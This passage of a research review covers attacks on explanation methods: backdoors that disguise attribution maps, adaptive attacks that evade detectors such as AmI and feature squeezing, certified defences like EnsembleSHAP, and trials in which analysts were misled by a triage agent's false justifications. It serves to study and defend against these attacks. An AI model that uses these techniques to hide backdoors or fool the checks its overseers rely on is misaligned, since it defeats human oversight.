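SentiNet did little better than chance against the disguised backdoor, since guessing would sort half of the pictures correctly. Both defences fail because they look for the trigger only in the areas the map highlights.

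Using a second interpreter works better if the attacker has not prepared for it. A model trained to fool gradient saliency produced Grad-CAM maps at a distance of 1.5 from the target, compared with 0.04 for a model trained to fool Grad-CAM. But when Noppel and colleagues trained one model against all three interpreters, the distances were only 0.03 to 0.05. They argue that an attacker cannot know which interpreter an analyst will choose, and that preparing for every interpreter would probably take too much computation.

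Noise was not much of a defense against the backdoor. Adding it to the pictures began to reduce clean accuracy at 0.25 standard deviations, but began to reduce the attack's success only at 2.5. Averaging gradient maps over 50 noisy copies of the input weakened the backdoor slightly, but not when the attacker included the averaging in training.

Other methods look for signs of tampering without relying on explanations. Fang and Choromanska tested four of them on their explanation-only backdoors:

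- Neural Cleanse, which looks for a trigger that changes labels, detected none of the attacked models.
- Activation clustering looks for differences between the network's internal responses to clean and triggered inputs. In most cases it could hardly separate them.
- Fine-pruning removes little-used neurons. The attack on the maps survived even when the pruning was heavy enough to harm accuracy.
- Denoising had no useful effect on the photo filter, but it cut the success of targeted attacks on X-rays from between 75% and 94% to between 16% and 20%, at some cost in diagnostic accuracy.

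Neural Cleanse had no changed labels to find in these models, so its failure here does not mean it would miss joint backdoors. A red herring or a full disguise changes nearly every label when the trigger is present, and disguising the map does not hide those changes. These experiments do not settle whether Neural Cleanse would catch such a backdoor.

According to the slides from Northeastern University, researchers adapted activation clustering and two other detection methods from other fields to malware classifiers, but none consistently found every backdoor. These backdoors change only the label.

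*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel et al., 2026) addresses a different threat. The training it studies is meant to protect an honestly built model against altered inputs, and a supplier who wants a backdoor has no reason to use it.

In their preprint, Noppel and colleagues observed that explanation-aware backdoors change a network's weights more than ordinary backdoors do. They suggest this could help detection but warn that large changes do not guarantee it. A supplier could discover that someone had replaced a deployed model by comparing it with a trusted copy, but a customer who has only ever received the tampered model has no such copy.

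## Tests of explanation checks against attackers who know about them

SentiNet and Februus found backdoor triggers until the attacker trained the model so that its explanations highlighted something else. Checks for altered inputs can fail in the same way, so a high detection rate on attacks that weren't designed to evade the check is weak evidence that it will detect adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

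Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, describe a detector as a second predictor that outputs 1 if somebody has tampered with the input and 0 if not. An attacker who knows this predictor can add it to the objective of a joint attack:

$$\min_x\;\; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}\big(f(x),c_t\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{int}}\big(g(x;f),m_t\big) + \mu\,\ell_{\mathrm{det}}(x)$$

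The new term $\ell_{\mathrm{det}}$ is small when the check raises no alarm, and $\mu$ sets its weight. A check withstands the attack only if no input the attacker can produce makes all three terms small. Noppel and Wressnegger found that defences against attacks on explanations were scarce compared with those against ordinary evasion.

### Strengthening the neurons that recognise faces

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) built AmI, a detector for face recognition, in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. They reason that a network should recognise people by features humans can see, such as eyes and noses. If a barely visible change makes the network name somebody else, those features are still the same, so the new answer must come from something else.

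AmI looks for this inside the network and does not compare attribution maps. To find the neurons that respond to noses, Tao and colleagues take a photograph and run two tests:

1. They replace the nose with other people's noses and note which neurons change by more than the median for their layer.
2. They copy the original nose onto other faces and note which neurons hardly change.

Neurons that pass both tests are "witnesses" for the nose. AmI then makes a copy of the network, strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons in the copy, and flags a picture if the two versions identify different people. Across seven kinds of attack on VGG-Face, a widely used face recognition network, it caught 94% of altered pictures on average and wrongly flagged 9.9% of untouched ones.

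In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) reduced the detection rate to 0%. The attack picks a wrong name at random and alters the picture until the original network assigns that name high confidence. If the second network doesn't give the same name, the attack starts again. This worked for every picture, with a median of 25 attempts, and no pixel changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. ADV², the joint attack on image classifiers, could change pixels by three times as much.

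The detection rates of 94% and 0% are compatible because the 0% rate applies to an attacker who can discard failed attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that about 2.7% got through and AmI stopped the other 97%. An attacker with a private copy of AmI can discard the failures unnoticed, but one who has to send each attempt to the real system would typically set off about two dozen alarms before succeeding.

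Carlini deliberately left AmI out of the attack's search, so the attack was not adaptive. The aim was to show that even a weak attacker could beat the defence. Carlini expects an attack aimed at AmI to be much more efficient.

### Retuning AmI

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, object that Carlini counted only the attacks AmI missed. They report that AmI catches Carlini's pictures after a change to one setting. Ma and Ye (2025) give fuller results in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*.

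The setting, $\beta$, controls how much AmI strengthens a witness. AmI multiplies a witness's activation *v* by

$$2.15 - \exp\!\Big(-\frac{v - v_{\min}}{\beta\,\sigma}\Big)$$

where $v_{\min}$ is the lowest activation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For a witness three standard deviations above the lowest, the default $\beta$ of 60 gives a factor of 1.20, and a $\beta$ of 5 gives 1.60. A low $\beta$ therefore distorts the second network more, which makes it more likely to disagree with the original whether or not anyone has altered the picture.

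Ma and Ye could not reproduce the published detection rates with the default setting. They matched them only by choosing a value of $\beta$ for each attack:

| Attack | Published rate | Rate with $\beta$ = 60 | $\beta$ that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first version | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second version | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Printed glasses, first version | 85% | 36% | 19 |
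| Printed glasses, second version | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| One large gradient step | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Several small gradient steps | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender has to fix $\beta$ before knowing which attack will come, so the published rates overstate what AmI can do in use.

Ma and Ye then used Carlini's code to make 6,705 pictures. With $\beta$ at 5, AmI caught all 1,320 that fooled the classifier, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the classifier labelled correctly. A detector that flagged every picture would also have caught all 1,320. The correctly labelled pictures were failed attacks, not ordinary photographs, so 92% is not quite the false alarm rate normal users would face, but no service could work with a rate close to that.

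Ma and Ye also did not try the adaptive attack in their retest, which would have meant putting the second network into the attacker's objective. They showed only that pictures made without regard to AmI do not pass the stricter setting.

They also found that the result depends on the software. AmI caught none of four successful attacks on Linux with one deep learning framework, and two of four on a Mac with another. These samples are tiny, but a defender would not expect the operating system to matter.

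### Looking for odd patterns in the map

Other detectors use the attributions directly. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2020) train a detector to tell altered inputs from normal ones by their SHAP values, which they call SHAP signatures. ML-LOO (2020) removes features one at a time, records how much the output changes, and measures how widely these changes are spread. PASA (2024) adds noise to an input and measures how much the prediction and the attributions change. Its developers tested it on security data as well as images.

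The toy detector shows how an adaptive attacker could respond to each of these signals. It computes max(0, 3*a* + 2*b* − 6*c*), and the attacker has added the benign trait *c* to a malicious file. Removing *a* or *b* from the altered file leaves its score at 0, but removing *c* raises it to 5. The one-at-a-time map is therefore (0, 0, −5), and its wide spread would reveal the attack.

If the detector scores two benign traits at −6 each, the attacker can add both. Removing any single trait then leaves the score at 0, because at least one benign trait remains and outweighs *a* and *b*. Adding the second benign trait therefore removes the whole signal from the one-at-a-time map. Every entry is zero, as it is for a harmless file with one benign trait.

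Noise fares no better. With one benign trait, a change of length 1/7, or 0.14, is enough to bring the altered file to the edge of the region where its score and gradient are zero. With two benign traits, it takes a change of

$$\frac{|3+2-12|}{\sqrt{3^2+2^2+6^2+6^2}} \approx 0.76$$

The same detector gives 0.65 for a harmless file with only one of the benign traits. The altered malware is now steadier under noise than this harmless file.

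SHAP remains informative for longer. It still assigns 1 to *a* and 0.67 to *b*, which a detector trained on SHAP signatures can use. But a detector trained on the signature of one-trait attacks, (1.5, 1, −2.5), may miss a nine-trait attack, whose entries for *a* and *b* are only 0.3 and 0.2.

These examples show that a weakness is possible, but not how often it occurs in real detectors. A defender should therefore ask for a test in which the attacker searches for inputs with ordinary-looking signatures, spreads or reactions to noise.

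### Feature squeezing before and after adaptation

Zhang and colleagues tested feature squeezing, a detector that does not use explanations, against attackers who knew about it. Feature squeezing simplifies a picture and raises an alarm if the classifier's prediction changes. One method rounds each colour value to fewer brightness levels. With 3 bits per value, the 8 levels are about 36 brightness steps apart, so a change of 8 steps alters the rounded value of only about one in five pixels. Another method smooths the picture by blending each pixel with its neighbours or with similar areas elsewhere.

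The researchers wanted to know whether controlling the map makes an attack easier or harder to detect. They tested ordinary PGD, ADV² against the interpreters MASK and RTS, and an adaptive version of ADV². The table gives the share of attacks that each squeezer detected on ResNet.

| Squeezer | PGD | ADV², MASK / RTS | Adaptive ADV², MASK / RTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit colour | 92.3% | 84.1% / 94.0% | 11.7% / 29.4% |
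| 3-bit colour | 72.7% | 89.2% / 88.3% | 35.9% / 13.9% |
| Smoothing over 3×3 pixels | 97.3% | 98.6% / 99.0% | 16.5% / 3.4% |
| Smoothing with similar areas | 52.3% | 74.7% / 75.3% | 51.7% / 29.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PGD and the basic ADV² are about equally easy to detect. That holds for 3×3 smoothing, but two other squeezers had detection rates 16 to 23 percentage points higher for ADV² pictures than for PGD pictures. Controlling the map may leave extra traces a defender could use, at least while the attacker ignores the detector.

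The adaptive version removed most of this advantage. Against smoothing, it adds a loss that keeps the predictions for the smoothed and unsmoothed pictures close. Against reduced colour, it first attacks the colour-reduced picture in steps of a whole brightness level, then searches near the original for a picture that the classifier treats the same way.

Adding a third aim, passing the detector, barely reduced the attacker's control over the explanation. Average overlap with the original map fell from 0.65 to 0.61 with MASK and rose from 0.93 to 0.94 with RTS.

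One squeezer still caught about half of the adaptive attacks on MASK. Zhang and colleagues wanted only to show that evasion was possible, so a more thorough attack might lower that figure. But they report results for each squeezer separately, and an attacker who has to evade all four at once might do worse. Feature squeezing can also raise false alarms. When Tao and colleagues tried it on faces, it flagged 23.3% of untouched pictures and caught only 55% of attacks.

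### Using several interpreters

ADV² pictures made to fool one interpreter usually look wrong to another, so Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the analyst several different maps. They name two obstacles. Interpreters often disagree when nobody has attacked, which makes their maps hard to combine, and an attacker can include every interpreter in the objective:

$$\min_x\;\; \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}\big(f(x),c_t\big) + \sum_j \lambda_j\,\big\|g_j(x;f)-m_j\big\|_2^2$$

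Here $g_j$ is the *j*th interpreter and $m_j$ is the map the attacker wants from it. Zhang and colleagues proposed this defence but did not test it.

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, tested a related idea, which is to average the maps. Suppose there is a true explanation $m^*$, and let $\bar m$ be the average of *J* maps. Then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|m_j - m^*\|^2 \;=\; \|\bar m - m^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|m_j - \bar m\|^2$$

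The left side is the typical error of a single method. The last term measures how much the methods disagree and cannot be negative, so the average map is at least as accurate as a typical single map. It may still be less accurate than the best single map. The equation involves no assumptions about an attacker.

For the attack test, Rieger and Hansen averaged three interpreters on a network called VGG16: gradient saliency, guided backpropagation (a variant that drops negative signals during the backward pass) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back layer by layer. The attacker knew the network, the three interpreters and their weights, and attacked the average, trying to make one picture's map resemble another's without changing the prediction. The table shows how much closer the attack brought the maps to the target, averaged over 100 pictures.

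| Explanation under attack | Rise in correlation with the target | Rise in overlap of the top 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| IG | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Averaging clearly helped against an attacker who had planned for it. But a rise of 0.54 in correlation is still large, and on a third measure, squared distance, the average was only slightly better than gradient saliency. All three methods also work backwards through the same network, so adding a method such as LIME, which uses only the network's outputs, might make the average harder to attack. Rieger and Hansen did not include such a method in this test.

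The experiment kept the prediction fixed, so it leaves open how an average would hold up against a joint attack.

Averaging can also make evasion harder for a defender to spot. Gradient saliency and IG give the altered toy file (1,1,1) an empty map, but SHAP gives it (1.5, 1, −2.5). The plain average of the three is (0.5, 0.33, −0.83), which dilutes the only map that revealed the attack. Rieger and Hansen's other method divides the average by the standard deviation across interpreters, so it gives less weight to features on which the interpreters disagree, and in this case those are the features that matter. Rieger and Hansen left that method out of the attack test because the division makes it awkward to optimise against.

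A program could instead raise an alarm when any one map looks wrong. This keeps SHAP's warning but adds false alarms. If three interpreters each wrongly and independently flag 5% of harmless files, the program flags about 14% of them.

It also does not stop an attack that affects every interpreter for the same reason. Adding redundant benign traits does this to the toy detector. An attacker who can change the model can also plant a backdoor that controls several interpreters at once. Low transfer mainly protects a defender from attackers who prepared for a different interpreter than the one the defender uses.

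### Training an interpreter on attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tried to close the gap between classifier and interpreter. Their method, adversarial interpretation distillation (AID), runs ADV² while the interpreter is learning. If *A*(*x*) is the picture that ADV² makes from *x*, AID adds this term to the interpreter's training loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{aid}}(x) = -\big\|g(x) - g(A(x))\big\|_1$$

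Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by making the two maps more different. The interpreter therefore learns to change its map when an attack has changed the label.

AID needs an interpreter that can be trained. Zhang and colleagues tested it on RTS, which is a neural network. Gradient saliency, IG, LIME and SHAP follow fixed procedures, so AID cannot adjust them.

In one experiment, the researchers added random noise that made the classifier mislabel 3% or 30% of pictures. On the mislabelled pictures, maps from the retrained RTS changed far more than maps from the ordinary version. This fits their claim that the retrained RTS follows the classifier more closely. However, an interpreter that reacted to any noise would produce the same result, so the comparison also needs noisy pictures that the classifier still labels correctly.

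In another experiment, ADV² produced convincing maps on the ordinary RTS but not on the version retrained with AID, where the maps of altered pictures were easy to tell from the originals. The two versions behaved almost identically on untouched pictures. This is encouraging, since RTS was the interpreter that ADV² had fooled most completely. But the experiment tested only one interpreter, against the same attack used to retrain it, and an attacker who knew about AID could change the search.

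AID would not help much against malware, because its loss penalizes maps that stay the same. A malware author wants to change the map that exposes the file, so a defender would need a loss with the opposite sign to keep an altered malicious file's map close to the original. This is a practical example of the conflict between notions of robustness that Noppel and Wressnegger describe.

### Voting over random subsets

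The evidence for the defences so far is experimental, and a better attack can always overturn it. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, instead prove that certain attacks cannot be hidden. They describe this as the first proof of robustness against explanation-preserving attacks.

The proof applies to a kind of classifier that decides by vote. It draws many random subsets of *k* of the input's *d* features, hides the rest, labels each subset with an ordinary base classifier, and outputs the most common label. An attacker who changes a few features affects only the subsets that contain them, which is why researchers already use such votes to defend predictions.

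EnsembleSHAP explains the vote by counting. If *z* is a random subset, *h*(*z*) the base classifier's label for it and $\hat y$ the winning label, the importance of feature *i* is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\Pr\big(i\in z \text{ and } h(z)=\hat y\big) = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(h(z)=\hat y \,\big|\, i\in z\big)$$

Each subset that votes for the winning label adds equal credit to the scores of its *k* features. The scores add up to that label's share of the vote, a property much like completeness. Wang and Jia also prove that the scores rank features in the same order as Shapley values for the vote. The classifier has to label the subsets anyway, so the explanation adds only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds. LIME or SHAP could require a million calls to the base classifier, if they used 1,000 altered copies of the input and the classifier labeled 1,000 subsets of each.

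The toy detector can serve as the base classifier, with subsets of two traits. For the original malicious file (1,1,0), all three subsets vote "malicious". After the attacker adds *c*, the votes are:

| Traits kept | Score | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 5 | Malicious |
| *a* and *c* | 0 | Benign |
| *b* and *c* | 0 | Benign |

The file passes as benign by two votes to one. Trait *c* is in both winning subsets and scores 1/3, while *a* and *b* score 1/6 each. The attack worked, but *c*, the trait that the attacker changed, is at the top of the list.

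### The certified detection size

Wang and Jia's theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. Suppose an attacker changes at most *T* features and the explanation lists the *e* features with the highest scores. The certified detection size is the largest number *r* such that every successful attack leaves at least *r* of the changed features on the list.

The proof works by contradiction. If fewer than *r* changed features are on the list, then at least *T* − *r* + 1 of them are missing from it, and at least *e* − *r* + 1 untouched features have taken places on it. Every missing feature must then score no higher than every untouched feature on the list. The proof shows when this is impossible:

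1. To change the result, the attacker has to win votes for the new label. Each subset that switches contains at least one changed feature, so the changed features gain importance. Let $\Delta$ be the original label's lead in vote share before the attack. Wang and Jia calculate that the total gain is at least $\Delta/2k$.
2. An untouched feature can gain only from subsets that it shares with a changed feature, which limits how far its score can rise.
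3. If the best missing feature must score higher than the worst untouched feature on the list, the assumption was false.

In symbols, the theorem certifies *r* if

$$\frac{\Delta/(2k)-(r-1)/d+L}{T-r+1} \;\ge\; \alpha_{(e-r+1)}+\frac{q}{d}$$

*L* is the sum of the *T* − *r* + 1 lowest scores for the new label before the attack, and $\alpha_{(j)}$ is the *j*th highest. Of the subsets that contain a given untouched feature, at most a share $q = 1 - \binom{d-1-T}{k-1}\Big/\binom{d-1}{k-1}$ also contain a changed feature. The left side is the lowest possible score of the best missing feature, and the right side is the highest possible score of the worst untouched feature on the list. Another condition, which considers the untouched features together, can also certify *r*.

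For the toy file, *d* = 3, *k* = 2, and the attacker changes one trait. All three original votes are for "malicious", so $\Delta$ is 1 and every score for "benign" starts at 0. Half of the subsets that contain an untouched trait also contain the changed trait, so *q* is 1/2. If the explanation lists one feature, the left side of the condition is 1/4 and the right side is 1/6, so the condition holds. Any single changed trait that makes this file pass as benign must therefore come first in the explanation.

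The calculation in step 1 is sound for one changed feature and two labels, as in the toy case, but it can fail with three labels. For example, if ten single-feature subsets cast five votes for A, four for B and one for C, an attacker who moves two votes from A to C makes B the winner by four votes to three. B has gained no votes, so the changed features have no importance for B. With several changed features, the calculation can fail even with two labels, because subsets that contain two changed features may switch away from the new label while subsets with one switch to it. The published figures for more than two labels, or for several changes, therefore need a more rigorous argument.

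Those figures are high. Wang and Jia divided pictures into small squares, treated each square as a feature and listed the top 5%. The table gives the average share of changed squares that the theorem certifies will be on the list.

| Picture collection | Accuracy of the vote | 1 square changed | 3 changed | 5 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
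| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

The certified share rises when the original vote is more one-sided, when the classifier draws more subsets, and when it hides more of the input. Hiding more also gives the base classifier less information. In these tests it saw only 5% of the squares at a time, which may partly explain the modest accuracy on two of the collections.

### Finding changed words

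Wang and Jia also ran two attacks on text classifiers, using short film comments (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDb) and news items (AG News). One was a backdoor attack that inserted the trigger "cf" three times. The other replaced words with synonyms until the label changed. The table shows the share of inserted or replaced words among the ten highest-ranked words.

| Attack and data | Shapley values | LIME | EnsembleSHAP |
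|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, SST-2 | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Backdoor, IMDb | 61% | 9% | 93% |
| Backdoor, AG News | 94% | 28% | 98% |
| Synonyms, SST-2 | 86% | 57% | 84% |
| Synonyms, IMDb | 24% | 6% | 29% |
| Synonyms, AG News | 52% | 26% | 53% |

EnsembleSHAP was much better than Shapley values at finding the trigger in long reviews, but the two performed similarly on synonyms. The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP a little, because Wang and Jia applied the other methods to the base classifier rather than the vote to save computation.

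The synonym attack on IMDb changed 14 words on average, so a ten-word list could not hold them all. Even so, only about a third of the listed words were ones the attacker had replaced. Wang and Jia study the certificate's settings on text with one to three changed words, far fewer than this attack changed.

Neither attack tried to control the explanation, so these results do not test EnsembleSHAP against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about it. Any assurance against such attackers has to come from the theorem, which is meant to cover every attack within its limits.

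### What the guarantee means for malware

A security company could build a voting detector around an existing classifier, because the method needs only the base classifier's labels. The company would have to run the classifier about 1,000 times per file, and might have to retrain it to handle hidden features, as Wang and Jia did for text. The guarantee would not apply to an ordinary detector explained with SHAP.

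The limit on changed features is a bigger problem, because malware authors can change more than a few features, and the certified share falls as *T* grows. The company also cannot compute the certificate for a new file, because the calculation starts from the votes on the unaltered version. It can only measure how well the method protects malicious samples it already has.

Even a perfect guarantee that changed features rank high in the explanation would not be enough for an analyst. In altered malware, the changed features are the harmless ones that the attacker added, so the analyst sees a file that the detector classifies as benign because of a harmless feature.

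In the toy case, a harmless file with traits *a* and *c* gets the same votes as the altered malware, two for "benign" and one for "malicious", and the same scores of 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The explanation of the malware is correct and the certificate holds, but the two files have identical explanation maps.

Smaller subsets do separate these two files. If the base classifier is given one trait at a time, its "malicious" votes for *a* and *b* outnumber its vote for *c*, so the altered malware no longer passes but the harmless file still does. In this example, the vote alone catches the attack, and the explanation does not improve detection.

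## Evidence from analysts and deployed systems

In the experiments on images and security data, researchers score a forged explanation by its distance from a target map. They use that distance as a proxy for whether the explanation would fool an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks and investigates alerts. The forgery helps the attacker only if an analyst opens the explanation and would have stopped the file if the explanation had looked wrong. Researchers have studied whether analysts open explanations and act on them much less than they have studied the maps.

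### An explanation tool in daily use

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) added an explanation display to software that eleven analysts at a large company used in their normal work. A classifier labelled PDF files and macros as malicious, benign or uncertain. The display used TreeSHAP to list the ten features that most influenced the label, with red bars for malicious evidence and green bars for benign. The researchers logged what the analysts clicked for 36 days before adding the display and 43 days after.

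The logs covered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" that needed deeper investigation. They opened an older explanation display for two of the nine events before the change, and the new one for two of the eight events afterwards. Their decisions did not become more accurate, although 17 events are too few to detect a modest improvement. Only one analyst answered the survey about trust.

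The display was in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training, so a better-placed tool might get more use. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues came to doubt the idea behind the display. An analyst has many detectors, which often give conflicting verdicts, and can also examine the file itself. Working out why one detector reached its verdict is often a slow way to decide whether the file is malicious.

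In the logs, the classifier had labelled 11 of the 17 events benign. Analysts agreed with ten of those labels and opened the explanation for two of those ten. An analyst disagreed with the eleventh, but nobody had opened its explanation, so the doubt came from some other source. It is unclear whether the analyst was right, because the investigation was still running when the data ended.

The researchers then interviewed three people who maintained the classifier and found them more interested in checking its output. All three wanted to see how confident the classifier was. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also suggest showing the total evidence for each label, because the top ten features make up only a small part of a prediction. Like a rescaled map, a top-ten list hides the total. Maintainers may therefore be a better audience for explanations than analysts, yet Nadeem and colleagues found that only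 22.3% of the security studies they reviewed supported the people who design models.

### Files that nobody reviews

When a malicious file evades a classifier, the classifier labels it benign, and analysts spend most of their time on alerts. The analysts in the TreeSHAP study probably saw files labelled benign because another detection rule had flagged them. An explanation can therefore expose an evading file only if something else first draws attention to the file.

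*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts per day for a security operations center (SOC), 62% of which go unread. A team that does not get through its alerts is unlikely to look through files that raised no alert.

Some products remove the inputs they classify as benign from analysts' review. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent assesses emails that employees have reported as suspicious. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), the agent closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts review only the rest. A phishing email that the agent judges harmless therefore escapes analyst review, whatever the explanation says.

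### What a person can check

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, ask which attacks remain possible when a person sees the input, the label and the explanation. They compare the model's label *f*(*x*) with the person's own judgment *h*(*x*) and the true class *y*. An ordinary attack on an image produces

$$f(x) \neq h(x) = y$$

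The model is wrong, but the person still recognises the picture. Anyone who sees the label will notice the mistake, so the attack works only if that person cannot step in. An explanation gives the attacker a way to argue for the wrong label. The framework's main cases look like this for a malicious file:

| Label | Explanation | Effect on the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | The alarm sounds, but the analyst investigates the wrong features |
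| Wrong | Fits the wrong label | The file passes as benign, for reasons that look benign |
| Wrong | Fits the true class | The file passes as benign, but the reasons point to malware |

Vadillo and colleagues add a case in which the explanation fits some third class, which cannot happen with a two-label detector. The case in the last row of the table helps an attacker mainly when the explanation is ambiguous enough to suit both labels, as the toy detector's SHAP map for the evading file, (1.5, 1, −2.5), is.

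Which attacks work depends on what the person knows. An expert who can classify the input unaided will notice a wrong label, so the attacker needs an input that is genuinely ambiguous. A person with partial knowledge will accept an explanation that agrees with what they understand. A person with no expertise may accept anything. Vadillo and colleagues place malware classification in this last case because the criteria for the decision are hidden or unknown.

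That seems too harsh on analysts, who have partial knowledge. They cannot recognise malware from its bytes as they would recognise a dog in a photograph, so *h*(*x*) has to come from tools, and the explanation may be one of them. But they know what many features mean. If the map for an app classified as benign highlights code that intercepts text messages, an analyst has a reason to investigate. A malware author therefore needs both a benign label and benign-looking reasons, which is the second row of the table.

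Vadillo and colleagues conclude that when people have no time to supervise decisions, any attack that changes the label is enough. This part of their framework applies to files that nobody reviews. The malware author then has to fool the explanation as well only if the file evades the classifier but sets off some other alarm. Vadillo and colleagues argue for what should deceive people, but they did not test the framework on human subjects.

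### Analysts given false reasons

No published study appears to have shown security analysts a forged attribution map. The closest evidence is Bono's trial of the Microsoft agent, which gave short written justifications for its verdicts. Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company and gave each 25 real emails to sort. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open its justifications, while a control group of 52 saw neither.

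The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced errors. Bono changed the verdict on ten malicious emails to "not malicious" and replaced each justification with one from a similar harmless email. An email impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, got the justification of a genuine Microsoft 365 message. This is close to what a malware author wants from a joint attack, because a malicious sample gets the explanation of a real benign one. Bono also gave five harmless emails a false "malicious" verdict. The table shows how often analysts called each kind of email malicious.

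| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts with the agent | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious (false) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (false) | 54% | 83% |

The agent made little difference when it called an email malicious, and neither difference in the first two rows is statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve those verdicts. The agent had a large effect when it called an email harmless. Analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails, compared with 17% in the control group.

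When the agent's verdict was wrong, the analysts who used it called the same share (54%) of malicious and benign emails malicious. The control group still told them apart, calling 83% of malicious emails and 48% of benign ones malicious. The agent's justifications did not help analysts notice which verdicts were wrong.

The trial cannot show how much of this came from the justifications. Analysts with the agent also saw its verdicts, and they started with the emails it had flagged as malicious. Bono had told them that verdicts of "harmless" were right 95% of the time, which is a good reason to accept one. The justification was in a separate text file, which some of them may never have opened.

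Bono takes the result as support for closing reports without review when the agent judges the email harmless, since analysts tend to agree with those verdicts. The figures can also be read as showing that analysts catch more of the agent's misses when they can't see its verdicts, though they also raise more false alarms. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent finds 80% of the malicious ones and is right about 80% of those it flags. Bono says both rates are close to Microsoft's internal measurements. The agent would then pass 880 emails as harmless, 24 of them malicious. If the trial's rates held, analysts who reviewed all 880 and could see the verdicts would catch about 13 of the 24 and raise about 120 false alarms. Analysts who could not see the verdicts would catch about 20 and raise about 300.

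Reviewing everything is therefore expensive, but it can still help. A team could review a random sample of "harmless" verdicts and hide the agent's opinion until the analyst has decided. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies language models that rely too much on security tools, summarises earlier research that found asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. According to the same summary, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A list of feature scores for a binary file is not easy to check.

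### Trust in other studies

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bars | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of prose | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
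| Counterfactuals ("if this address were not on a threat list ...") | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar with optional prose | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The least experienced participants trusted the prose explanations too much and sometimes accepted them without question. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether any of the four styles is better than no explanation. It also doesn't report separate results for alerts where the recommendation was wrong, which would be needed to test explanations as a second line of defence. None of the four styles was an attribution map.

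Surveys suggest that analysts would make little use of an explanation map. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. The interviewees rarely mentioned using detailed graphs of feature contributions during live work, and asked for a short summary, the evidence and the next step. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability* (2023), Bhusal, Shin and colleagues also asked security experts about current explanation methods and judged the methods' usability very poor.

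At the same time, participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study were willing to accept explanations from less accurate systems if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The researchers collected opinions rather than measuring decisions, and they found many participants through personal referrals, but their findings are consistent with the Microsoft trial. An attacker may gain more from a believable account of the evidence than from well-forged feature scores.

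Research outside security supports this. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate their trust in AI answers to exam-style questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Each answer came with a written explanation, and 30 of every 40 answers were wrong. In about 65% of ratings, people said they had relied mainly on the explanation, and their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When people relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

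The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because people who spot an error will probably credit their own knowledge and so not count as having relied on the explanation. Fan and colleagues also filtered out the least convincing explanations beforehand. Still, an analyst who cannot judge a binary directly more closely resembles the people who relied on the explanation. Trust in wrong answers was also about one point higher on hard questions than on easy ones.

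Domain knowledge does not fully protect people from misleading explanations. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), experts who saw a model's actual rules found it untrustworthy. Simplified, misleading explanations that left out race and gender led other experts to trust it, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations. These explanations described a whole model, so they resemble a dishonest supplier's scaffolding attacks more than a forged map for one file.

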